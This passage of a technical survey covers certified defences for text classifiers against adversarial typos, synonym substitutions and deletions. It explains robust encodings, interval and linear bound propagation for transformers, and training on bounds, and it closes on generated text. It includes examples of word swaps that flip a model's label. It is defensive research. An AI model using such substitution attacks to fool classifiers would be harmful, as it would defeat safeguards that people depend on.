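Some typos could come from more than one word. "Aut", for example, could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", so those two words need the same code if the typo is to have no effect. The strictest encoding gives the same code to any two words that share a typo, and therefore to all words connected by a chain of shared typos. But these chains also connect words that share no typo with each other, such as "at" and "about", and the model can then no longer tell them apart.

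A second encoding therefore balances stability, meaning that all the misspelled versions of a sentence have few different encodings, against fidelity, meaning that common words keep separate codes. An algorithm starts with 100,000 words in separate clusters and repeatedly merges the pair that most improves a weighted sum of the two, until no merger improves it. A typo that could come from several words receives the code of the most frequent one.

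A sentence can then have several encodings, but usually only a few. Of the film-review sentences, 66% had exactly one, whatever typos the attacker made. The researchers could therefore run the model on every possible encoding and measure its robust accuracy exactly, instead of estimating it from an attack and a proof. These are averages over six language-understanding tasks:

| System | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under a search attack | Exact robust accuracy |
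|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT, random typos added to the training data | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| BERT behind a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| BERT, strictest encoding | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT, balanced encoding | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced encoding lowers accuracy on unaltered text by about ten points, but attacks then lower it little further. On film-review sentences alone, its robust accuracy was 80.7%. Huang and colleagues reached 73.1% by training on proven bounds, although they allowed at most three typos per sentence. Much of this difference probably comes from BERT, which correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered sentences before any defence, compared with 79.8% for their shallow network.

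Synonyms are harder to group. Jia and colleagues considered a shared code for film reviews, where each word has up to eight permitted substitutes. Each word would have to share a code with its substitutes, their substitutes, and so on, which would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one class. That class would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", and a classifier that cannot distinguish these words is of little use for judging reviews.

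Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, avoided this collapse by merging only some of the synonyms. Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. It gives each word without a code the code of its closest encoded synonym. If none of its synonyms has a code, the word becomes its own code. The algorithm then assigns the word's code to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

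This keeps the groups small, but two synonyms can get different codes depending on the order in which the algorithm reaches them, and an attacker can still exploit such pairs. For a convolutional network (CNN), the method lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews only from 88.7% to 86.8%. Under three attacks, accuracy fell to between 66% and 72%, compared with 4% to 13% for an ordinary network. A CNN trained on proven bounds scored about 72% under the same attacks but only 78.6% on unaltered reviews. Synonym encoding was therefore more accurate on unaltered reviews and gave similar protection against two of the three attacks, but without a proof that a better attack would fail.

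### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) lets words keep their own embeddings and instead bounds how far the permitted edits can move each activation. In 2019, Jia et al. and Huang et al. adapted the method, originally developed for image classifiers, to text.

The calculation starts with the embeddings. Let $S_i$ be the set of words permitted at position $i$, including the original word, and let $\phi(w)_j$ be coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$. The limits for this coordinate are

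$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j.$$

Together, these limits form a box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words. The small perturbations that Miyato and colleagues used in adversarial training are not guaranteed to cover all of these embeddings.

The limits then pass through the network one operation at a time:

1. A linear layer computes $a^\top x+b$ with fixed weights $a$ and $b$. Its output lies between $\mu-r$ and $\mu+r$, where

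$$\mu=a^\top\frac{\ell+u}{2}+b,\qquad r=|a|^\top\frac{u-\ell}{2}.$$

   Here $\mu$ is the output at the centre of the box, and $r$ is the furthest the output can move from it.

2. A monotone activation function $\sigma$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases as its input rises. The new limits are therefore $\sigma(\ell)$ and $\sigma(u)$.

3. When the network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the text, IBP multiplies their limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

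4. Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. The weight at position $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\ell_j}}.$$

   Exchanging the upper and lower limits gives the smallest possible weight.

The first two rules came from earlier work on images. Jia and colleagues derived the other two because attention and LSTMs need them. The last step gives a lower and an upper limit for each logit. If the correct label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit, the model is certified robust on that text.

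A small example shows how IBP can fail to certify a robust model. Suppose a one-word text has three permitted versions, with embeddings (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.1). The correct label is positive, which the classifier predicts whenever the score $x_1+x_2-1$ is above zero. The three versions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the classifier is right on all of them, and the true minimum score is 0.2.

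The box runs from 0.8 to 1.1 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The linear rule gives $\mu=0.25$ and $r=0.35$, so the score lies between −0.1 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the corner (0.8, 0.1), where there is no word. Because this limit is below zero, the classifier gets no certificate.

Changing the coordinates solves the problem. If the network represents each word by $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, the first coordinate lies between 1.2 and 1.3. The score is this coordinate minus 1, so its lower bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum. The classifier makes the same predictions, but IBP can now certify them.

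Jia and colleagues let their networks learn such a change of coordinates. They pass each pre-trained embedding through a learned linear layer and a monotone activation, then draw the box around the results. Without this layer, their CNNs reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews held out for development, and drawing the box before the layer did not help. When they drew it after the layer, a CNN reached 72.5%.

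### Training on the bound

IBP certifies almost nothing for an ordinarily trained network, because its limits become too wide. But training can change the network to make them narrower. The calculation consists of simple operations with gradients, so the upper limit on the loss can be part of the training objective. If $U(x)$ is this limit, Jia and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\kappa\,U(x)\Big].$$

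The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. They used a final value of 0.8 for film reviews, and Huang and colleagues settled on 0.75 for a similar objective. To compute $U$, one sets the correct label's logit to its lower limit and all the others to their upper limits.

The boxes start small and widen during training. With $\phi(x_i)$ as the embedding of the original word, the temporary limits are

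$$\phi(x_i)_j-\epsilon\big(\phi(x_i)_j-\ell_{ij}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x_i)_j+\epsilon\big(u_{ij}-\phi(x_i)_j\big).$$

The box grows from a single point at $\epsilon=0$, where training is ordinary, to its full size at $\epsilon=1$. For the CNN, $\epsilon$ rose from 0 to 1 over the first 40 passes through the data, and $\kappa$ rose to its final value at the same time. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6%. It lowered the certified accuracy of a simpler network, which averages the embeddings of all the words, from 68.8% to 46.6%. Keeping $\kappa$ constant worked slightly better than raising it gradually.

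The researchers tested five networks trained this way. In addition to film reviews, they used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker could change only the hypothesis.

| Task | Network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
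| Film reviews | Average of embeddings | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| | CNN | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| | LSTM | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI | Sum of embeddings | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| | Small attention network | 72.4% | 73.7% |

The two measures are close for all five networks. The LSTM did worst, perhaps because it processes a review in a long chain of steps and the limits can widen at each step. Long chains are not always a problem, though, since an LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on an artificial task in which it had to remember the first of up to ten words while an attacker could replace every word in the middle.

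The certified CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, so poor generalisation does not fully explain its 81% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Making the network larger did not help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, but computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack on the same reviews.

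The certified CNN also failed differently from ordinary networks. Successful attacks on it usually changed only a couple of words, and its confidence in the original answer had been above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for an ordinary network. Successful attacks that depended on many simultaneous changes almost disappeared. Adding random substitutions to the training data did not have this effect, because random samples cover very few of the possible combinations.

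Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews. Without this step, a network could have achieved high certified accuracy by relying on these words, which the attacker could not replace. The certificates would still have been correct, but they would have depended on an artificial restriction on the attacker.

Later results on the same kind of task are similar. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* describes small two-layer recurrent networks, which, like LSTMs, read text in order. IBP certified none of the ordinarily trained networks against word substitutions, and attacks cut their accuracy to about 50% or less. The best network trained on a bound classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly and had certificates for about 75%. For 72.2% of reviews, the certificate also held when any number of copies of another altered text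 preceded the review. This extends the guarantee to much longer inputs, but certified accuracy on the reviews alone is barely higher than in 2019.

Some researchers have tried to limit the network's derivatives instead of propagating intervals. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, use numbers $M_j$ that the slope of an output $F$ in each input coordinate can never exceed, and similar limits $T_{jk}$ on its second derivatives. If a substitution changes the embeddings by $\delta$, they prove that

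$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\le\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Training then reduces both sets of limits. The first sum is already a valid bound, because $M_j$ limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, so adding the second sum can only loosen the guarantee. Penalising curvature might still make a network more robust in practice.

Bouri and colleagues report gains of up to 23.4 points in "certified robust accuracy" over an earlier method that limits only the slopes. But their experiments measure accuracy under attack, which does not prove robustness, and the figures leave out examples that the model misclassified before the attack. The largest gain is for a CNN that sorts questions by topic. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for the earlier method. Counting all questions, accuracy under attack rose from about 49% to 57%. Counting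 all film reviews, the new method did worse than the earlier one for CNNs and better for LSTMs.

### Limiting the number of edits

A separate box at each position allows every word to change at once. This suits Jia and colleagues' specification, but Huang and colleagues allowed at most three typos per sentence. Boxes would also have covered sentences with a typo at every position, which would have made the bounds needlessly loose.

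They therefore used a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. Let $x$ be the list of embeddings for the whole sentence, and let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the corresponding lists for all the versions with exactly one typo. For up to $\delta$ typos, the corners of the simplex are $x$ and the points

$$v_m=x+\delta(p_m-x).$$

Each $v_m$ exaggerates a single typo by a factor of $\delta$. A sentence with typos $m_1,\dots,m_\delta$ in different positions has the embeddings

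$$x+\sum_{k=1}^{\delta}(p_{m_k}-x)=\frac1\delta\sum_{k=1}^{\delta}v_{m_k}.$$

This is an average of corners, so it lies inside the simplex. If there are fewer typos, the remaining terms in the average are $x$.

The sentence "You 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, each with one permitted replacement. One, two or three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions, but the simplex has only 27 corners. A linear function on a simplex is always smallest and largest at a corner, so the first layer only has to be computed at each corner, keeping the lowest and highest values. From the second layer onwards, ordinary IBP is used, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of permitted typos.

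Huang and colleagues compared three measures, including a check of every permitted version. The film sentences allowed three edits and the news articles two. The table leaves out the film-sentence typos, where adversarial training failed most badly under the full check:

| Task | Training | Unaltered text | Under the HotFlip attack | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
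| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | On the proven bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| News articles, typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | On the proven bound | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Training on the bound gave the most robust network on both tasks, but for synonyms it beat adversarial training by only two points. Adversarial training kept or slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text, while training on the bound lowered it by two to three points. When the perturbation set is small, the main advantage of training on the bound may be that it gives a proof of robustness.

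In one error that only the full check found, replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in a sentence saying that a film "fails loudly in execution" changed the predicted label from negative to positive.

The choice of embeddings mattered here too. Huang and colleagues repeated the synonym experiments with embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. This made the simplex smaller, and the share of sentences that IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%. The increase was largest for an ordinarily trained network and a single substitution. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

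### A specification about deleted words

All of these specifications require the label to stay the same, but a model can also respond too little to a change. In an SNLI example from *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a classifier was 86.4% confident that a sentence about a little boy in a blue shirt implied that a boy dressed in blue was holding a toy. Deleting some of the words in the first sentence raised its confidence to 91.9%.

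For a fifth of the test pairs, a search could delete at least 78% of the words in the premise without making the model less confident. The model may be relying on a few telltale words instead of comparing the two sentences, and ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this.

Welbl and colleagues therefore required that deleting words should never make the model more confident in its original answer. If $\hat y$ is this answer and $S(x)$ contains every version of the text with some premise words missing, the specification is

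$$P(\hat y\mid x')\le P(\hat y\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x'\in S(x).$$

They chose this as a cautious requirement because it is hard to say how much confidence should fall when a particular word is removed. It has exceptions, since deleting a word such as "somewhat" can strengthen a statement and justify more confidence, but such words were rare in their data.

They tested the same kind of small attention network as Jia and colleagues. Deleting a word with attention weight $P_r$ changes every other weight $P_k$ to $P_k/(1-P_r)$, so that the weights still add up to one. They computed this exactly for every possible single deletion and took the lowest and highest values as bounds. They then extended these bounds to any number of deletions and used IBP for the remaining layers.

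These are the results on SNLI. The last two columns count only pairs that the model also classified correctly:

| Training | Accuracy | Proven to meet the specification | No violation found by a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, using the search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
| On the proven bound | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% |

Training on the bound greatly increased the number of certificates, but more than 80% of the pairs still had none. On MNLI, a similar collection with longer and more varied texts, this training raised the certified share from 7.8% to 17.4%. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

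In the table, the adversarially trained model appears to meet the specification more often than IBP can prove. Welbl and colleagues confirmed this on texts of up to 12 tokens, where they could check every possible deletion. The adversarially trained model was correct and met the specification on 31.9% of these texts, but IBP could certify only 5.1%. For the model trained on the bound, the figures were 20.7% and 19.3%. Certified training therefore produced more proofs but a less robust model. It favours networks that are easy to analyse, which are not always those that satisfy the specification most often. The result did not hold on MNLI, where a search found violations in most of the adversarially trained model's correct answers.

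### What the certificates leave out

Word-by-word substitution cannot turn an active sentence into a passive one, move a clause or express the same opinion in a different way, so the certificates do not cover such paraphrases. This gap is serious because paraphrases are among the most effective attacks on chat models. Jones and colleagues say that sentence insertion and changes of word order are also hard to handle with robust encodings.

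Jia and colleagues also left word insertions and deletions for later work. In a network that reads words in order, inserting one word moves every later word by one position, so the box at each position would have to cover the neighbouring words as well as the substitutes. Welbl and colleagues' certificates cover deletions, but they limit only the model's confidence and do not guarantee that its label stays the same. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) addresses insertions and deletions more directly. Its certificates hold up to a fixed Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another.

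The list of substitutes can be too short. In the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no substitutes, so the certificates hold only if an attacker leaves those words unchanged. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences require the defender to know the attacker's list of synonyms, which is often unrealistic. Their own tests suggest that this matters less in practice. When they attacked an IBP-trained CNN with substitutes from three different sources, it kept the right label on about 76% of the reviews it had classified correctly before the attack, whichever source they used. This is encouraging, but results from particular attacks don't guarantee robustness to other lists.

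The list can also contain words that are not interchangeable. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues published, "worst" became "toughest", "badly written" became "desperately written", "a creepy guy" became "a terrifying buddy", and "incredible", describing how a film was made, became "unthinkable". Most readers would probably still recognise the opinion in a long review, but one bad substitute could reverse the meaning of a short one. The specification would then require the wrong label, and training would push the model towards it. A proof cannot reveal such errors because it assumes that the listed words are interchangeable.

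## Why the proven bounds loosen inside a transformer

Most text classifiers trained on interval bounds are shallow. Jia and colleagues included one small network with attention, but a transformer repeats attention in every layer. Interval bounds lose information whenever a network combines numbers that depend on the same input, and attention does this several times per layer.

### How attention widens the intervals

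An attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ for one token with a key vector $k_j$ for another. With $d$ entries per vector, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{m=1}^{d}q_{im}k_{jm}.$$

After softmax, the head uses the resulting weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose $d=64$ and every query and key entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a range of 0.40. The sum of 64 products has a range of 25.6, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives each score a range of 3.2. With two tokens, the IBP bounds on the difference between their scores are −3.2 and 3.2, so the weight on the first token can be anywhere from $1/(1+e^{3.2})\approx0.04$ to 0.96. With only 10% uncertainty in each entry, these bounds therefore give almost no information about which token the head attends to.

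Much of this range is impossible. Both scores use the same query, so their difference is $q\cdot(k_1-k_2)/8$, which is at most $64\times1.1\times0.2/8=1.76$. This limits the weight to between 0.15 and 0.85. The real range is usually narrower, because all 64 entries of a query depend on the same token vector and can rarely reach their extremes together. IBP cannot use either fact because it keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number.

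The weighted average adds a further error. Suppose the value entries also lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so that any weighted average of them must too. IBP multiplies each weight by each value separately, without using the fact that the weights sum to one. This gives a lower limit of $2\times0.04\times0.9\approx0.07$ and an upper limit of $2\times0.96\times1.1\approx2.11$. After a single attention head, the calculated range is ten times as wide as the true one.

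### Depth and residual connections

A residual connection adds the output of part of a transformer layer to a token's running vector. IBP adds the ranges of the two even when one value offsets the other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the layer adds $-x/2$, the sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but IBP gives −1.5 to 1.5. The next layer starts from this wider range.

The errors multiply with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers in their image classifiers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Attention also spreads the uncertainty across the text. After one layer, changing a single word can affect the vectors at every position, so all the queries, keys and values in the second layer are uncertain.

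In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on small sentiment classifiers. They computed the certified radius, the largest change to a word's embedding for which a method can prove that the label stays the same. On Yelp customer reviews, the average radius from IBP was 0.00031 for a transformer with one layer, 0.00000022 for two layers and 0.0000000007 for three. Each extra layer cut the radius by a factor of at least 300. By comparison, the closest real word that changed the label was at a distance of about 1 from the original word's embedding.

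In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to train BERT on interval bounds. A CNN trained this way was certified robust on 68.6% of film reviews, but the bounds for BERT were too loose to use, and the paper reports no figure for it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to intervals that grow exponentially with depth. Their own method puts a shallow CNN in front of BERT, uses interval bounds only for the CNN's output, and certifies the rest of the model by adding random noise and taking a majority vote. This certified 76.5% of film reviews.

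### Bounds that keep track of the input

Linear bounds retain some of the dependence that intervals discard. For each number $z$ inside the network, the method stores two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings $x$:

$$a^\top x+b\;\le\;z\;\le\;a'^\top x+b'.$$

In the residual example, the coefficients of $x$ and $-x/2$ combine to give $x/2$, so the range is exact. The method turns the functions into numbers only when it needs a bound. If the embeddings can move up to $\epsilon$ from $x_0$, the lower bound is $a^\top x_0+b-\epsilon\|a\|_2$.

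Nonlinear steps still need an approximation. For the products in attention, with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, Shi and colleagues used

$$l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y.$$

The lower bound on $xy$ follows from $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$, and the upper bound follows from a similar inequality. When $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, each bound is off by at most 0.04, while the plain interval for $xy$ is 0.40 wide. The method splits softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounds each step in turn.

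One can carry these linear functions forward from the embeddings, or start at a later layer and substitute backward until only the embeddings remain. Going backward gives tighter bounds, but in attention it requires tracking every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues went forward through attention and backward through everything else. On models a quarter of the usual width, this gave almost the same radii as a fully backward calculation and took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180.

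Their main models had one to three layers and vectors with 256 entries. The researchers also removed a division from the normalisation step to tighten the bounds, which barely affected accuracy. They tested ten correctly classified texts from Yelp and ten from SST, a set of film-review sentences, and changed one word's embedding at a time. The average certified radius on Yelp was 0.483 for one layer, 0.149 for two and 0.072 for three. These radii are much larger than IBP's, but they still shrink quickly with depth. With one layer, the radius was 48% of the distance to the closest word that changed the label, and with three it was 7%. Part of this gap may be real vulnerability, because the certificate covers every point within the radius, including points that match no word.

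Shi and colleagues used these bounds only to check finished models. They left out BERT because the bounds would have been too loose.

### Deeper models and several changed words

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applied linear bounds to transformers with up to 12 layers. They argued that splitting softmax into separate steps loses the connection between its inputs, and derived a linear bound for the whole function. Because a token's weight always rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, they could choose a slope for each score separately. This avoids considering a number of cases that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

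The reported radii were larger than those from Shi and colleagues' method on the same models, by 3% to 7% for three-layer models on SST and by a factor of up to 2.2 for six-layer models on Yelp. Run times were similar. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker change several words at once, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. For a three-layer model on SST, the radius fell from 0.337 for one word to 0.149 for two and 0.047 for five. The calculation for five words took about seven seconds.

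However, the published formula doesn't always give a valid bound. Suppose two tokens start with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5, and the first score can rise by up to 1 while the second can fall by up to 1. Either full change alone raises the first token's weight by 0.23, to 0.73. For both changes together, the formula adds the two increases and gives a lower bound of 0.96, but the true weight is only 0.88 because softmax levels off as a weight approaches 1. The proof doesn't account for this interaction between the scores. Unless the program used a different formula, the reported radii are not certificates.

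Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, improved the bound on products instead. The lower bound above touches the true product at the corner $(l_x,l_y)$, but an equally good one touches it at the opposite corner:

$$u_y x+u_x y-u_xu_y\;\le\;xy.$$

Any weighted average of the two is also valid. Shi and colleagues always used the first. The new method uses gradient descent to adjust the average for each text, to raise the lower limit on the correct label's lead. Adjusting it for each text makes sense because a bound that is tightest on average may not be tightest at the input that matters for the proof.

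The adjusted bounds gave a larger radius than the fixed ones in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were modest. For three-layer models, the average radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Testing one radius took up to 100 seconds with the adjusted bounds, compared with 21 seconds with the fixed ones. Finding the largest radius for one word took about 15 tests, so it could take up to 25 minutes.

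All three methods checked models only after training. These are their average radii for one changed word. They come from different models and texts, so small differences between the methods mean little:

| Method | Layers | Yelp | SST | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0.483 | 0.454 | About 25 s on narrower models |
| | 3 | 0.072 | 0.173 | |
| Zhang and colleagues (bound not always valid) | 3 | 0.181 | 0.337 | 6 s per word |
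| | 6 | 0.008 | 0.111 | 16–22 s per word |
| | 12 | – | 0.005 | 53 s per word |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 | 0.323 | 0.468 | |
| | 3 | 0.142 | 0.279 | Up to 100 s per radius tested |

Other kinds of bounds may loosen less with depth. Zhang and colleagues also ran DeepT, an older method based on zonotopes, which are shapes that represent how several numbers vary together. With six layers on Yelp, DeepT certified an average radius of 0.088, about 11 times that of GaLileo and 16 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. With 12 layers, the radius was 0.025 and each calculation took nearly two minutes.

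### Training on linear bounds

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) made linear bounds practical for training. Earlier researchers had to derive and program the bounds by hand for each architecture. Xu and colleagues wrote software that computes the bounds for any network by working through its sequence of operations, much as existing software computes gradients. The bounds have gradients too, so training can improve them.

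They used the software to train a transformer on SST-2, a two-label version of SST, against an attacker who could replace up to six words with synonyms. For speed, they computed the bounds inside the network with IBP and used backward linear bounds only for the output.

A linear bound also makes it easy to respect the limit on the number of replacements. Each word contributes a separate amount to the bound, so there is no need to try every combination. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest possible total after the first $i$ words if the attacker has replaced $j$ of them. If $e(w_i)$ is the embedding of word $i$, $c_i$ contains its coefficients and $S_i$ contains its synonyms, then

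$$g_{i,j}=\min\Big(g_{i-1,j}+c_i^\top e(w_i),\;\;g_{i-1,j-1}+\min_{w'\in S_i}c_i^\top e(w')\Big).$$

The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. These are the results for the transformer:

| Training | Method of proof | Unaltered text | Certified, one word changed | Certified, up to six changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | Linear bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
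| On interval bounds | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| On combined bounds | Intervals, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The first two rows describe the same network, so the difference between 0.6% and 38.7% comes entirely from the proof. After training on a bound, the choice of proof mattered much less, because training had produced a network that intervals could bound well. Certified accuracy was the same whether one word or six could change, probably because the intervals inside the network already allow every word to change at once, whatever the limit.

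This seems to be the largest language model trained on bounds passed through all its layers. It is far less accurate than BERT on unaltered sentences. Zhao and colleagues' system is larger, but the bounds in its training cover only the CNN in front of BERT. As recently as 2026, Huang and colleagues limited their tests to three layers because of the available verification methods and computing power.

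### Why looser bounds can train better

A tighter bound on the robust loss ought to be a better training target. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that this would be true if training always found the best possible parameters. Let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta,r)$ be the share of inputs that bound $r$ certifies for a network with parameters $\theta$. If $r_1$ is always tighter than $r_2$, then

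$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,r_1)\;\ge\;\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,r_2),$$

because $r_1$ certifies every input that $r_2$ does. In practice, however, image classifiers trained on intervals often end up with higher certified accuracy than those trained on tighter bounds.

This happens because gradient descent works badly on the losses that tighter bounds produce. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes these losses as discontinuous, less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the parameters. For example, some methods for computing tighter bounds approximate a function with one of two lines, and a tiny parameter change can switch the line and make the loss jump. Interval bounds change more smoothly, so training can reduce them steadily.

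Xu and colleagues' combined bounds beat pure intervals on both text and images, an apparent exception. But in the image experiments, they gradually replaced the linear bounds with intervals and trained on intervals alone for more than half the run. This suggests that tighter bounds can help early in training even if intervals are better to train on later.

Loose bounds also rule out many accurate networks, because a network can satisfy them only if its intervals hardly widen from layer to layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures tightness on a scale where 1 means that intervals lose no precision as they pass through the network. Training a small image classifier on intervals for large perturbations raised its tightness to 0.98. The paper concludes that robustness generally doesn't require such high tightness.

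Müller and colleagues proposed a compromise called SABR, which passes a small box through the network instead of the whole perturbation set:

1. Run an attack to find a damaging input within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. Draw a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and move the box if necessary so that it lies inside the perturbation set.
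3. Use IBP to bound the loss over this box, and update the parameters to reduce the bound.

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training on intervals, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues prove that when a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they found in trained networks, an activation function's output box grows more than proportionally with its input box, so halving the input box more than halves the average output box.

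The loss no longer covers the whole perturbation set, so it is not an upper bound on the robust loss. Certificates have to come from a stronger verifier that runs after training and combines tighter bounds with a search that splits difficult problems into cases.

Two papers from 2026 add an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a student to produce internal features similar to the teacher's while also reducing a loss that mixes attacks with interval bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead. If $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities from the teacher and student, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an attacked image and $U(x)$ is the interval bound on the loss, they minimise

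$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,U(x).$$

The student learns to respond to the attacked image as the teacher responds to the original, and the second term makes it easier to verify. Melis and colleagues report the following results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet:

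| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, certified | TinyImageNet, unaltered | TinyImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.0% | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| De Palma | 81.6% | 64.6% | 43.8% | 27.9% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The teacher for the CIFAR-10 student in the last row correctly classified 88.7% of unaltered images and 72.4% of attacked ones, but the verifier could not certify its predictions on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The student was somewhat less accurate but much easier to verify. The gains depend on the size of the perturbation. When an attacker could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 8/255, all four methods certified between 35.3% and 35.8% of images, while a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound certified 40.4%.

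None of this work involved language. The image networks had seven layers and no attention, and their final certificates came from searches that do not yet scale to transformers as large as BERT. One could train a transformer on small boxes, but it would still be difficult to prove afterwards that it met the specification.

### From one label to generated text

A certificate for a classifier covers a single decision. It guarantees that the correct label's logit stays above any other label's, a condition that is linear in the logits. A chat model makes such a decision for every token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

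Suppose the model always picks the most likely token. If a proof shows that the first token is the same for every input in the perturbation set, it can treat that token as fixed at the next step. If the bounds allow two possible tokens, the proof has to cover both. With two possibilities at each of 50 positions, there are about $10^{15}$ possible answers. A single box could cover all the possible tokens, but it would widen the intervals at the next step. Most chat models also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a proof has to bound the probability of a bad answer instead of showing that one token is always the most likely.

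The number of possible tokens adds to the difficulty. A classifier with two labels needs one comparison, while a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs 31,999 at every position. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation for many labels by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each comparison. With this method, training on their image tasks took three to five times as long as ordinary training, even with 200 labels. But their network's certified accuracy was only 8.7% on small versions of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels.

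Some conditions on generated text would still suit this approach. For a particular forbidden string $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$, the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ begins with it is

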